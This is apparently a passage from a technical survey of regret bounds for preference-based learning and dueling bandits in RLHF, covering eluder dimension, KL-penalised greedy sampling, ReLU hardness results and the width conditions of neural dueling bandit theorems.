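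To learn from comparisons, the learner must also know how reward gaps become probabilities. Wang and colleagues construct three outcomes for which outcome 1 beats 2 with probability 0.7, 2 beats 3 with probability 0.8, and 1 beats 3 with probability 0.903. These probabilities fit the sigmoid with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but they also fit another increasing function with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A lottery that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 otherwise is worse than outcome 2 under the first set of rewards and better under the second. (The paper swaps the two lottery probabilities, but its conclusion requires this order.) This ambiguity is a problem for theorems about randomised policies, but not for a dueling bandit that only has to find the best single response, because any increasing function preserves the ranking.

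### Bounds for preference learning

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, were the first to prove regret bounds for preference-based reinforcement learning with general function classes. Their learner compares two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and also has to learn how actions change the state. A dueling bandit is the case with a single step, where only the preference part of the bound remains:

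√(D · log N · T), up to logarithms.

Here D and N describe a class of preference functions, which assign a win probability to every pair. The algorithm keeps all policies that no other policy clearly beats, and plays the two whose comparison is most uncertain. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true preference function and that some policy wins against every other policy at least half the time, but it does not require a hidden reward. For preferences that are linear in d features, Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d√T, which matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

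Their regret is in units of win probability, and its formula does not contain κ. Under the BTL model, converting to reward increases the bound by only a small factor. A response that is worse by Δ loses to the best one with probability σ(Δ), and σ(Δ) − ½ is at least Δ/5.3 when B = 1 and Δ/12.1 when B = 3. The larger increase comes from D. For a win probability that is an increasing function of a linear score, Chen and colleagues bound the eluder dimension by d·ρ² up to logarithms, where ρ is the ratio of the function's largest slope to its smallest. For the sigmoid, ρ = κ/4, so ρ² is 5.7 for B = 1 and about 10,000 for B = 3. A localised eluder dimension can avoid this exponential growth in B.

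Wang and colleagues assume that the reward class contains the true reward and that a known function, such as a sigmoid, with slope at least 1/κ converts reward differences into preference probabilities. Their algorithm P-OMLE picks the policy with the highest plausible lead over the reference and uses log loss to update its confidence set. For a single step, its regret is of order κ√(D · log N · T), where D is the eluder dimension of the reward class with added constants. This regret counts only the chosen policy, but the reference response also appears in every comparison. If the reference response is worse than the best response by 0.4, it adds 0.4T to the two-arm regret. The theorem therefore does not guarantee sublinear two-arm regret, although the learned policy improves.

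Their other method, the Preference-to-Reward Interface, lets an existing reinforcement learning algorithm use comparisons in place of rewards. When the algorithm needs a reward, the interface checks whether all plausible reward functions give roughly the same value for the response's lead over the reference. If they do, it returns that value without a new human comparison. Otherwise it repeats the comparison m times and estimates the lead from the average answer. The eluder dimension limits how many responses need repeated comparisons, so the number of human judgments does not grow with the number of training samples. But m is of order κ²D·log(D/δ)/ε₀², where ε₀ is the permitted error. For D = 100, rewards between 0 and 1, ε₀ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this expression is about 8 million, before multiplying by the unspecified constant. The analysis treats the repeats as independent, which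 is implausible if the same person answers them.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner choose the prompt as well as the two responses. The general algorithm in its appendix eliminates responses that another response clearly beats, then plays the widest remaining pair across all prompts. After T comparisons, the best response to any prompt beats the final policy's choice with probability at most ½ plus a term of order √(D · log N / T). This guarantee covers the final policy on its worst prompt, but it does not bound the regret on prompts that arrive from users, because the learner never has to answer them during training.

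The theorem again assumes that the class contains the true preference function, and that every prompt has a response that wins at least half the time against each alternative. For the BTL model with linear rewards, Das and colleagues get D of order κ²d·log T and a gap of order κd/√T. Their separate analysis of the linear case improves κ to √κ with a property of the sigmoid that the general argument does not use.

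To show why choosing prompts can help, Das and colleagues construct a pool in which one prompt has unusual features. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 random comparisons, a learner ranks that prompt's responses the wrong way round with probability at least 98%. The loss on this prompt is about 11.5 units of reward, but averaged over the pool it is about 0.0001, so the example matters only if performance on the worst prompt matters.

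In an experiment with film reviews, Das and colleagues selected comparisons using linear widths computed from GPT-2 features. A reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen this way, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. This supports selecting comparisons by uncertainty, but it does not test the general algorithm, which would have to search a whole function class.

| Result | What it bounds | Order for one-step problems | Who chooses the prompt |
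|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Loss of both policies, in win probability | √(D · log N · T) | The environment |
| Wang and colleagues, P-OMLE | Loss of one policy, in reward | κ√(D · log N · T) | The environment |
| Das and colleagues, general class | Final policy's worst gap, in win probability | √(D · log N / T) | The learner |

All three results need D to be small for the class in question, which is far from automatic for neural networks.

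### Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty

Developers who train language models with RLHF usually do not maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The objective is

J(π) = E[r⋆(x, a)] − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀),

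where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy gives response a a probability proportional to π₀(a|x)·exp(η·r⋆(x, a)). It is random, and small changes in the reward change it only slightly.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret of order log T is achievable for this objective without optimism. The algorithm computes no widths and adds no exploration bonus. In each round, it samples one response from the policy that is optimal for the current maximum-likelihood reward and the other from π₀.

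The central step is that regret becomes quadratic in the estimation error. If π̂ is the optimal policy for an estimated reward r̂, then

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ η · E[(r̂ − r⋆)²],

where the expectation is over responses from a policy that is optimal for some reward between r̂ and r⋆. The reason is that J is smooth and flat at its maximum, so a small step away from π⋆ has no first-order cost. Suppose two responses have rewards 1.0 and 0.6, π₀ gives each a probability of one half, and η = 1. The best policy picks the better response with probability 0.599. If the learner overestimates the gap by 0.1, it uses 0.622 instead and loses 0.0012. If it overestimates the gap by 0.2, it loses 0.0047, about four times as much. Without the penalty, the learner picks whichever response looks best, and an error just large enough to reverse the ranking costs the full gap.

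In the linear proof, √T comes from converting a sum of squared widths, which grows only logarithmically, into a sum of widths. Under the KL penalty, the proof uses the squared widths directly, so it avoids this step and the √T it produces. Wu and colleagues therefore define their eluder dimension as the largest possible sum of squared, normalised widths over reward gaps, with each term capped at 1. For linear rewards, this is essentially the sum in the elliptical potential lemma.

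The learner can do without optimism because π₀ already explores. With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy gives each response a probability within a factor e^η of its probability under π₀. Comparisons against samples from π₀ therefore cover every response that a candidate policy might use, and an error that matters to any of them eventually shows up in the data. The resulting bound is of order

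e^η · D · log(NT/δ).

The factor e^η comes from relying on π₀. It is 2.7 for η = 1, about 22,000 for η = 10 and 4.9 × 10⁸ for η = 20. For rewards with a range of 2B, the exponent becomes 2Bη. Earlier optimistic algorithms avoid this factor, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, but they need confidence bounds that often take a lot of computation. The paper also has a version with explicit constants for comparisons collected in advance. In that version, the sample size needed for an error of ε contains the factor 6η·e^(2η+1)/ε, so raising η from 1 to 10 multiplies the required sample size by more than 600 million.

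D and log N also appear in the logarithmic bound without a square root. Ignoring constants, this bound is smaller than √(D · log N · T) only once T exceeds e^(2η) · D · log N, up to logarithms. For linear rewards, D and log N both grow like d·log T, so the bound is of order e^η·d²·log²T, and with 4,096 features d² alone is about 17 million.

Unlike two-arm regret, regret under the KL penalty compares the learned policy with π⋆, which is itself random, and ignores the response sampled from π₀. For example, suppose that a prompt has rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, π₀ picks uniformly, and η = 1. Even when the learned policy equals π⋆, its average reward is 0.69 and that of π₀ is 0.57, so the two-arm regret is about 0.74 in every round. Raising η to 10 reduces the part due to π⋆ from 0.31 to 0.007, but the part due to π₀ stays at 0.43. A bound of order log T for the penalised objective is therefore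 compatible with linear two-arm regret.

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods in simulations with six options and linear rewards in 25 dimensions. The regret curves had similar shapes, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. All the simulations used η = 1, where the exponential factor is still small.

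## How large the eluder dimension of a neural network is

For a neural network, the eluder dimension D can be so large that the regret bound √(D · log N · T) is useless. A single ReLU unit, the basic component of many networks, is enough. It takes d inputs x, computes the weighted sum θ·x + b, and outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, written relu(θ·x + b). Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, let x range over the unit ball and allow all weights with ‖θ‖² + b² ≤ R². For every ε between 0 and R/4, they prove

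dim(F, ε) ≥ (R/4ε)^(d/2).

Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) independently proved a similar bound in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. With d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, although the unit has only 11 parameters. For linear functions with ten features, weights of length at most 1 and the same ε, the standard explicit upper bound is 556. With 4,096 inputs, the formula for the unit gives about 10^2,863.

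### The sphere-packing proof

Take R = 2 and choose a set U of unit vectors such that any two of them have an inner product of at most 1 − ε. Each u in U defines a candidate reward

f_u(x) = relu(u·x − (1 − ε)).

The candidate for u outputs ε at x = u. At any other point v in U, the sum is zero or negative, so the candidate outputs 0.

Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere and the learner queries the points of U one by one. The candidate f_u fits all the answers perfectly until the learner reaches u, where it is wrong by ε. Every point is thus independent of the ones before it, and the eluder dimension is at least the number of points in U. (The definition requires a difference of more than ε, but the weights are well within the limit R = 2, so the bumps can be slightly taller.)

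The last step is to count the points. Two unit vectors have an inner product of at most 1 − ε exactly when they are at least √(2ε) apart. Li, Foster and colleagues use a packing bound of (1/δ)^d points at distance δ, which gives (1/(2ε))^(d/2) points here. Rescaling the functions gives the result for other values of R. However, this packing bound is for the solid ball, and the sphere has one dimension fewer, so the exponent should be (d − 1)/2 for very small ε. The worked example still holds, because comparing areas on the sphere directly gives more than 70 million points.

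The bound also holds when rewards are replaced by comparisons. To show this, we pair each point u with the zero input, where every f_u is zero because its weighted sum is negative. The reward gap between u and the zero input is then f_u(u), and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If the zero input is not available, one point of U can take its place, which shortens the sequence by one.

The regret proof can use a coarser scale ε, which adds a term of order εT to the regret bound, but this does not help much. With the corrected exponent, the eluder bound on average regret per round falls at best like T^(−2/(d+3)). For d = 10, reducing this bound tenfold would take about three million times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many for a √T regret bound.

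### A hard problem or a loose measure

Dong and colleagues prove that for ReLU units with a bias, any algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in d to find the best option. In one of their examples, the reward is relu(θ·a − 0.9), where a is a point on the unit sphere. The best reward is 0.1, but most options have reward 0. The reward is positive on about one part in 12,500 of the sphere when d = 10, and on less than one part in 10¹⁸ when d = 50.

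The proof uses many candidates whose bumps do not overlap, so each query can test at most one of them. If the learner makes fewer queries than half the number of candidates, there is a candidate whose bump it misses with probability at least one half, even if it observes rewards without noise. The dueling version is no easier, because a comparison can test at most two candidates and its outcome is a fair coin flip when both options miss the bump.

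Dong and colleagues' exponents appear to be about twice as large as they should be, because a bump of height ε has a radius of order √ε, not ε. With this correction, their argument gives a regret of at least order T^(7/9) for d = 10. The eluder bound can give T^(11/13) at best, so the eluder dimension is not especially loose for this class.

A regret bound based on the eluder dimension can be very loose for a closely related class. The definition uses only differences between functions, so changing the sign of every reward leaves the dimension unchanged. But each bump then becomes a dip, and almost every option is optimal. For rewards of the form 1 − relu(θ·x), which are concave in x, Foster and Rakhlin obtain regret of order √T times a polynomial in d, using an algorithm that does not rely on optimism.

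A measure that takes the best option into account can distinguish bumps from dips. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes one, the dissimilarity dimension, which never exceeds the eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of candidates in which each candidate's best option has nearly the same, clearly suboptimal reward under all later candidates. If the dips do not overlap, each option is bad for at most one candidate, so such a sequence has length at most two. For the bumps, the dimension is still exponential. The paper proves a regret bound that is polynomial in this dimension, so a small value would contradict the hardness result.

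### Where optimism fails

Even when the true reward is simple, an optimistic learner can waste exponentially many rounds. Dong and colleagues show this with the class

(1/64) θ₁·a + α · relu(θ₂·a − 31/32), with α between 0 and 1.

The true reward has α = 0, so it is linear and its maximum is 1/64. But the learner cannot rule out a bump in a region it has not tried. On half of the sphere, such a bump would raise the reward to at least 1/32, twice the true maximum. The optimistic learner therefore keeps trying new regions, and each attempt rules out only a small patch. For a smoothed version of this problem, a method that climbs the estimated reward needs only polynomially many samples. That method could miss a bump, though, whereas the optimistic learner uses some of its samples to check for one.

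In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, an optimistic learner has high regret on a problem that another learner can solve with little regret. The problem has 1,024 ordinary options and ten special ones, whose rewards of 0 or −1 encode the number of the best ordinary option in binary. A learner that tries each special option a few times can identify the best option and incur no further regret. An optimistic learner never tries them, because every candidate reward function gives them a reward of zero or less, and its regret is of order √(1,024 · T). Posterior sampling has the same problem, and a dueling rule that plays only options that could still be best would also skip the special options.

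### Conditions that make the problem easier

Repeating a query cannot produce a new surprise, so the eluder dimension never exceeds the number of distinct queries. With 1,000 fixed prompts and 16 responses to each, there are 120,000 pairs, so the dimension is at most 120,000 for any network. This bound helps only if prompts recur. If every round brings a new prompt, the bound is only D ≤ T, and √(DT) can be as large as T.

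It would also help if the inputs occupied only a few dimensions. But if the last hidden states of all available responses filled the unit ball of a k-dimensional subspace, the packing construction would still work there, with k in place of d. The worked example shows that even k = 10 is too large for a useful bound.

A nonlinear function class can have a small eluder dimension. A parity function takes d inputs, each +1 or −1, and multiplies a chosen subset of them. Li, Foster and colleagues show that the class of all parities has eluder dimension at most d. But writing every parity as an increasing function of a linear score requires at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features. With 40 inputs, the eluder dimension is at most 40, while such a representation needs more than a million features.

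The proof recodes +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, which makes parities linear in arithmetic modulo 2. If a new input is a sum of earlier inputs modulo 2, any two parities that agree on the earlier inputs also agree on the new one. An eluder-independent sequence must therefore be linearly independent, so it has at most d members when each input has d coordinates. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from such examples that eluder bounds are far more powerful than bounds for linear or generalised linear models. This holds for parities, but it gives no reason to expect a trained network to have a small eluder dimension.

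Some ReLU networks do allow √T regret with a different algorithm. Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, consider a reward that is the sum of k ReLU units and prove regret of order kd√T for long enough runs, up to logarithms. Their theorem requires that

- the units have no bias, weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of 1;
- no two weight vectors are nearly equal or nearly opposite;
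- the options form the whole unit sphere;
- the learner observes noisy rewards directly.

The packing construction does not work here because the units have no bias. A unit without a bias is active on half of the sphere, so random options quickly reveal it. The algorithm starts with random options until it can determine which side of each unit's kink an option lies on, excluding options very close to a kink. On the remaining options, the reward is linear in 2kd known features, so the algorithm can switch to a linear bandit method.

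In theory, the random phase must last at least on the order of k¹³d⁷ rounds, and longer if the best option lies close to a kink. With k = 5 units and d = 10 inputs, k¹³d⁷ is about 10¹⁶. In their simulations, however, Xu and colleagues used only 20 random rounds out of 1,000, and their method still had lower regret than a linear method and three neural ones. The proof may therefore require a much longer random phase than the method needs. If the feedback were comparisons instead of rewards, the linear dueling proof could cover the linear phase, but the random phase would need a new estimation result.

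Another way to avoid this problem is to aim for a local maximum, an option that no small change improves. Dong and colleagues fit a model to the reward, its slope and its curvature, and then play the option with the highest predicted reward. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, regret against an approximate local maximum is of order T^(3/4) and depends only logarithmically on d. If the reward is also concave, every local maximum is global, and ordinary regret is of order T^(7/8).

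This method is hard to apply to comparisons. It measures slopes from the rewards of two options a tiny step apart, which requires continuous options and noiseless rewards. In a dueling bandit, a reward gap of 0.001 changes the win probability from 50% to 50.025%, and it takes about four million comparisons to reduce the noise in the estimated probability to the size of that change. It is also unclear what a tiny step between text responses would be.

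### Bounds for other classes

Many papers prove regret bounds for any class with a small eluder dimension and leave the dimension as a symbol in the bound. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026), for example, extends a reinforcement learning result from linear functions to every class with bounded eluder dimension. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) lists linear, quadratic and generalised linear functions among commonly used classes. All three are built on linear functions of known features.

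Restricting a class to low rank does not always reduce the eluder dimension that enters a regret bound. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models preferences with an unknown d × d matrix of rank at most 2r. The eluder dimension of this class is still of order d², although the logarithm of its covering number is only of order dr. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, d² is about 16.8 million and dr is about 33,000. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that the eluder dimension of sparse linear rewards is of order d, however few weights are nonzero.

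*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) bounds the task-eluder dimension, a variant designed for learning a sequence of tasks. The bound is of order k·log(1/ε) for k-dimensional linear representations, and it requires the excess loss to track the distance between weight vectors. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) bounds the eluder dimension for sums of absolute values of linear functions. Up to a logarithm, this bound is the dimension of the space that contains the underlying matrices.

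| Class | Eluder dimension, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Linear in d features | d·log(1/ε) |
| Quadratic in p features | at most p²·log(p/ε) |
| Increasing function of a linear score, slopes between μ and L | at most (L/μ)²·d·log(1/ε) |
| Preferences given by a d × d matrix of low rank | d² |
| Parities of d inputs | at most d |
| One ReLU unit with a bias | exponential in d |

The slope condition in the third row offers less protection when units are combined. A single leaky ReLU meets the condition because it has a small positive slope s for negative inputs, where an ordinary ReLU is flat. The combination leaky(z) + s·leaky(−z) is zero for negative z and equals (1 − s²)z for positive z. Two leaky units can therefore reproduce an ordinary ReLU unit, and Dong and colleagues note that their lower bound extends to two-layer leaky networks. They also get a similar result for the square of a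 ReLU, so smoothing the kink this way doesn't remove the hardness.

No eluder bound for transformers seems to have been published. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) bounds the pseudo-dimension by counting the arithmetic operations and exponentials that a transformer computes. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of points at which functions in a class can realize every pattern of values above and below chosen thresholds. A bound on it can help control log N, but not D. A single ReLU unit with ten inputs has pseudo-dimension 11 but an eluder dimension in the millions.

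Adding functions to a class never lowers its eluder dimension. If a transformer class can represent one biased ReLU unit on d-dimensional hidden states, and the available texts produce hidden states spread over the sphere, the exponential lower bound also applies to the transformer class. A small upper bound for transformers would therefore require restrictions on the weights or the inputs.

When a paper leaves D as a symbol, a reader should look for a class for which the paper computes it. If the only examples are linear or generalised linear, the theorem may add nothing for a network. The computation should also cover reward gaps over the prompts and responses that can occur, and use the same scale ε as the regret proof. At ε = 1/T, the ReLU formula with d = 10 and R = 1 gives (T/4)⁵, which exceeds T once T is at least 6.

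## Treating a wide network as linear: neural dueling bandits

The linear proof needs features that stay fixed while the learner collects comparisons, but training a network changes its features. In a very wide network, small changes to each weight are enough to change the output substantially. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights therefore stays almost constant during training, so it can serve as a fixed feature vector. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma and colleagues use this to extend the linear proof to rewards estimated by a neural network. Their theorem requires a width that no real network has, although their algorithms did well in small simulations with narrow networks.

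### The network near its initial weights

Write h(x; θ) for the network's output on input x, which combines a prompt with a response. Let θ₀ be the initial weights and g(x) the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. For weights close to θ₀,

h(x; θ) ≈ h(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in θ − θ₀, even though g(x) is a nonlinear function of x. Once the initial weights are drawn, the learner can compute g(x) for any input, so g can replace the known feature map φ.

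A small example shows why width helps. Suppose a network has m hidden units and output (1/√m) Σ vᵢ·relu(wᵢx), where every wᵢ is 1, half of the vᵢ are 1 and the other half are −1. At x = 1 the output is 0. If wᵢ and vᵢ both increase by δ in every unit where vᵢ is 1, the expansion predicts an output of √m·δ, while the true output is √m·(δ + δ²/2). With 100 units and δ = 0.1, the prediction is 1 and the true output is 1.05. With 10,000 units, δ = 0.01 gives the same prediction, and the true output is 1.005.

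The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is g(x)·g(x′)/m. It measures how much a training step that raises the output on x also raises the output on x′. As the width grows, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends on the architecture but not on the random initial weights.

Verma and colleagues keep the weights close to θ₀ with a penalty. After t comparisons, the learner minimises

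(1/m) × (total log loss) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

The network initially outputs 0 for every input, so it gives each option in a comparison a win probability of 1/2, and the log loss of each comparison is log 2. The training objective therefore starts at t·log 2/m. As long as training lowers the objective, the penalty is at most this starting value, so the weights move by at most 2√(t/(λm)). This bound shrinks as the network gets wider, but the length of g(x) grows like √m, so the output can still change enough to fit the rewards.

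### The two algorithms

In each round, the learner retrains the network on all past comparisons. The first algorithm then uses the network's outputs as estimated rewards to pick a greedy option and an optimistic challenger, as in the greedy limit of CoLSTIM.

The challenger's bonus is again β times the width of the pair. The feature difference of a past pair is now zₛ = (g(aₛ) − g(bₛ))/√m, and the matrix of past comparisons is

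Vₜ = λκ·I + Σ zₛzₛᵀ.

The width sₜ(u) of a pair with feature difference u depends on Vₜ as in the linear proof. (Verma and colleagues write κ for the reciprocal of κ here.)

In the Thompson sampling version, the learner still chooses the first option greedily. For every option, it then draws a lead over the first from a normal distribution whose mean is the predicted lead and whose standard deviation is β times the width. It plays the option with the largest draw as the second.

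Vₜ has one row and one column for each weight, so for a 7-billion-parameter model it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The learner can compute the same widths from a matrix with one row per past comparison, but it still needs the full gradient for every candidate response.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides the BTL model, the theorem has four main conditions:

- rewards lie between −1 and 1;
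- the kernel matrix H of all TK inputs (K options in each of T rounds) is positive definite, with smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀ > 0;
- every input vector has length 1, and its two halves are identical;
- the width m exceeds a polynomial in T, K, κ, 1/λ₀ and the depth of the network.

The learner can always satisfy the condition on the two halves by replacing a unit vector x with (x, x)/√2. The initial network then processes each half with the same weights and subtracts one result from the other, so its output is exactly zero. The matrix is positive definite if no two inputs are parallel, as Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Neural Logistic Bandits*. A repeated prompt-response pair violates this condition, but one can build the matrix from the distinct inputs only.

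Realizability is not on the list because it follows from the other conditions. When H is positive definite and the network is wide enough, the gradients of the TK inputs are linearly independent. Some weight vector θ_f then reproduces the true reward exactly on all of them:

r⋆(x) = g(x)·(θ_f − θ₀).

The distance between θ_f and θ₀, multiplied by √m, is at most S = √(2rᵀH⁻¹r), where the vector r lists the true rewards of all TK inputs. The theorem treats S as a constant, but the listed conditions guarantee only that S is at most √(2TK/λ₀). If S grew like √T, the regret bound would be linear in T. To avoid this, the true reward must be smooth as measured by the kernel, meaning that inputs with high kernel similarity must have similar rewards.

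### From the linear proof to the neural one

Apart from linearisation errors, the proof follows the linear one closely.

| Linear proof | Neural proof |
|---|---|
| Known features φ(x) | Initial gradients g(x)/√m |
| True weights w⋆ of length at most B | Change in weights θ_f − θ₀, of length at most S/√m |
| Ellipsoid around the fitted weights | The same ellipsoid, with its radius increased to cover linearisation error |
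| Regret of at most 3β × width per round | At most 3β × width + 6ε |
| Sum of squared widths at most 2d·log(1 + T/d) | At most a constant times the effective dimension d̃ |

The ellipsoid takes the most work to adapt from the linear proof. There, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives an equation for the error in the weights. For a network, the same equation contains the outputs and gradients at the trained weights, but the proof needs the linear approximation and the gradients at θ₀. Verma and colleagues bound the two differences separately and show that both vanish as m grows. The argument works at any point where the derivative is zero and the loss is no higher than at the start of training, so training does not have to find the global minimum.

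The confidence theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network's predicted reward gap for every pair in every round is within

β·sₜ(u) + 2ε, with β = κ√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + S√(λκ) + 1,

of the true gap. The first two terms of β correspond to the noise and penalty terms of the linear radius. The 1 covers linearisation errors on past comparisons, and ε is the linearisation error on the options being compared.

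Verma and colleagues define κ from the true reward gaps alone, but their proof applies it to slopes of the sigmoid between the true and the fitted gaps. This step therefore also needs the fitted gaps to stay in the same range as the true ones, which the training procedure does not enforce.

The effective dimension is

d̃ = log det(I + (1/(λκ)) Σ zzᵀ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of options in all T rounds, including those the learner never played. It takes over the role of the determinant ratio in the elliptical potential lemma. Because the sum covers all pairs, Verma and colleagues expect d̃ to be larger than the corresponding quantity for ordinary neural bandits. Adding up the rounds gives

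Two-arm regret ≤ 3β√(2c₀Td̃) + 1,

where c₀ ≥ 1 bounds the squared length of z. (Verma and colleagues state the result for average regret.) The bound is of order κd̃√T + S√(λκd̃T), and it is sublinear if S stays bounded and d̃ grows more slowly than √T, which is a separate condition to check.

Thompson sampling has a regret bound of the same order but with much larger constants. The proof relies on a draw being optimistic with probability at least about 5%. With five options, the multiple of β × width is about 2,900 by round 1,000, compared with 3 for the optimistic rule.

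This theorem is compatible with the exponential lower bounds for ReLU units with a bias. If the reward is zero except on one narrow bump, S or d̃ must be large enough that the theorem's bound does not fall below those lower bounds.

### How wide the network has to be

For a network with L layers, Verma and colleagues give the linearisation error after t comparisons as

ε = C·L³·√(log m)·(t/λ)^(4/3) / m^(1/6),

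where C is a constant. It falls more slowly with width than the error in the small example, since the bound also has to cover deep networks, where small weight changes can switch units on or off.

Over T rounds, these errors add about 6Tε to the regret. For the total to stay bounded, ε must be at most of order 1/T. If the depth, λ and the logarithm are held fixed, this means

T^(4/3)/m^(1/6) ≤ 1/T, so m^(1/6) ≥ T^(7/3) and m ≥ T¹⁴.

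With T = 1,000, the width would have to be about 10⁴², and a single matrix between two hidden layers would have 10⁸⁴ entries.

The paper's width condition agrees with this calculation. It has four parts, which require m to be at least of order T⁴K⁴, T⁸, T¹⁴ and T¹⁴. One T¹⁴ comes from adding the errors over all rounds, as above, and the other from linearisation errors in the confidence radius. The two T¹⁴ parts also include a high power of the depth and bound m/(log m)³ instead of m. With all constants set to 1, the logarithms alone raise the required width for T = 1,000 from 10⁴² to about 10⁴⁸.

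However, the exponent 4/3 appears to be a slip for 2/3. Verma and colleagues start from a general lemma in which the error is proportional to √m·τ^(4/3), where τ = 2√(t/(λm)) is the distance the weights can move. Substituting τ gives (t/λ)^(2/3), which Bae and Lee also obtain from the same lemma. With this correction, the calculation requires m ≥ T¹⁰, or 10³⁰ for T = 1,000.

Bae and Lee's own theorem, for ordinary bandits with yes-or-no feedback, has a width condition with a T¹⁶ term. Their proof also covers weights reached by a limited number of gradient steps, even if the derivative is not zero there. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) reduces the requirement for dueling bandits to T⁶ by using only the last layer's features for exploration. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

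| Analysis | Required width | Width for T = 1,000 | Comparisons covered at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, as printed | T¹⁴ | 10⁴² | 1 |
| Verma and colleagues, corrected exponent | T¹⁰ | 10³⁰ | 2 |
| Bae and Lee (ordinary bandits) | T¹⁶ | 10⁴⁸ | 1 |
| Oh and colleagues | T⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 4 |

The regret bound becomes useful only after far more than 1,000 comparisons. If d̃ stayed at 100, with c₀ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound of Verma and colleagues would fall below the trivial bound of 4T only after about 1.1 million comparisons, even without the term for S. The printed condition would then require a network width of about 10⁸⁴, and the corrected one about 10⁶⁰.

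These conditions are sufficient for the proofs but may not be necessary for low regret. A narrower network may still learn well, but the theorem then provides no guarantee.

### Simulations with narrow networks

Verma and colleagues tested both algorithms on two synthetic rewards, 10(x·θ)² and cos(3x·θ). Each round offered five options, each with five features drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had two hidden layers of width 50, and they repeated every experiment 20 times. Both neural algorithms had lower regret than CoLSTIM and two other linear methods, as expected, because a linear function of x cannot represent either reward. Regret rose when they increased the number of options or features from 5 to 25.

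The tested algorithms differ from the analysed ones in several ways. They recomputed all gradients, including those for past pairs, at the current weights, whereas the theorem uses gradients at θ₀. The determinant argument behind the potential lemma does not apply when the gradients change. Their penalty pulled the weights towards zero instead of θ₀. They also fixed the exploration multiplier at 1, whereas the theorem, in the same units, would set it to at least 8 + S for rewards between −1 and 1, whose gaps reach 2.

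The square reward also violates the assumed bound of 1. It averages about 5.6 over random features and weights, and can reach 250. The cosine reward satisfies the bound. The simulations support using a network's gradients to guide exploration, but they do not test the theorem, because a width of 50 is too small to meet its condition even at T = 2.

### Using the slope of each comparison

Verma and colleagues replace the slope of the sigmoid in every comparison with its smallest possible value, 1/κ. This introduces the factor κ into the regret bound, and κ grows exponentially with the reward scale B. Bae and Lee instead weight each comparison's term in the matrix by the sigmoid's slope for that comparison.

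Earlier work on linear logistic bandits had done this too, but its confidence bounds depended on the number of features, which for a network would be the number of weights. Bae and Lee avoid this dependence by tracking the size of the accumulated noise as a single number from round to round, instead of bounding it in every direction of the weight space. Their concentration inequality depends on a log-determinant, as d̃ does, and their first algorithm has regret of order d̃√(κT) for fixed S.

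Bae and Lee say in a remark that their result extends to neural dueling bandits and improves the bound from κd̃√T to d̃√(κT). This reduces a factor of 9.5 to 3.1 for B = 1, and 405 to 20 for B = 3. However, the two papers define κ differently. Bae and Lee take the smallest slope over all weight vectors within the distance allowed by S, so their κ grows exponentially with S even if the true rewards are small. Their bound also contains a factor of S².

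The second algorithm estimates the slopes with the network itself. For ordinary bandits with yes-or-no feedback, the leading term of its regret bound is of order d̃√(T/κ*), where 1/κ* is the average slope at the best option. The bound also has a term of order κd̃², which depends on T only through d̃ and logarithms.

In simulations with three synthetic rewards and three classification datasets, the second algorithm had the lowest regret, below that of Verma and colleagues' method for yes-or-no feedback. None of these tests used pairwise comparisons. The simulations used κ = 10 throughout, although one of the rewards was 20cos(x·θ). At a reward of 20, the inverse slope of the sigmoid is about 4.9 × 10⁸.

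### Exploring with the last layer

Oh and colleagues train the whole network but compute widths only from its last hidden features. Their matrix therefore has one row per feature instead of one per weight, which made the algorithm about 28 times faster than using full gradients. These features change during training, so the regret bound needs an extra term of order

T·d³·E^(4/3)/m^(1/6),

where d is the number of features and E measures how far the network's predictions are from the true rewards. With m of order T⁶, the factor T cancels. The authors assume that E stays bounded as T grows, although it summarises errors on all TK inputs.

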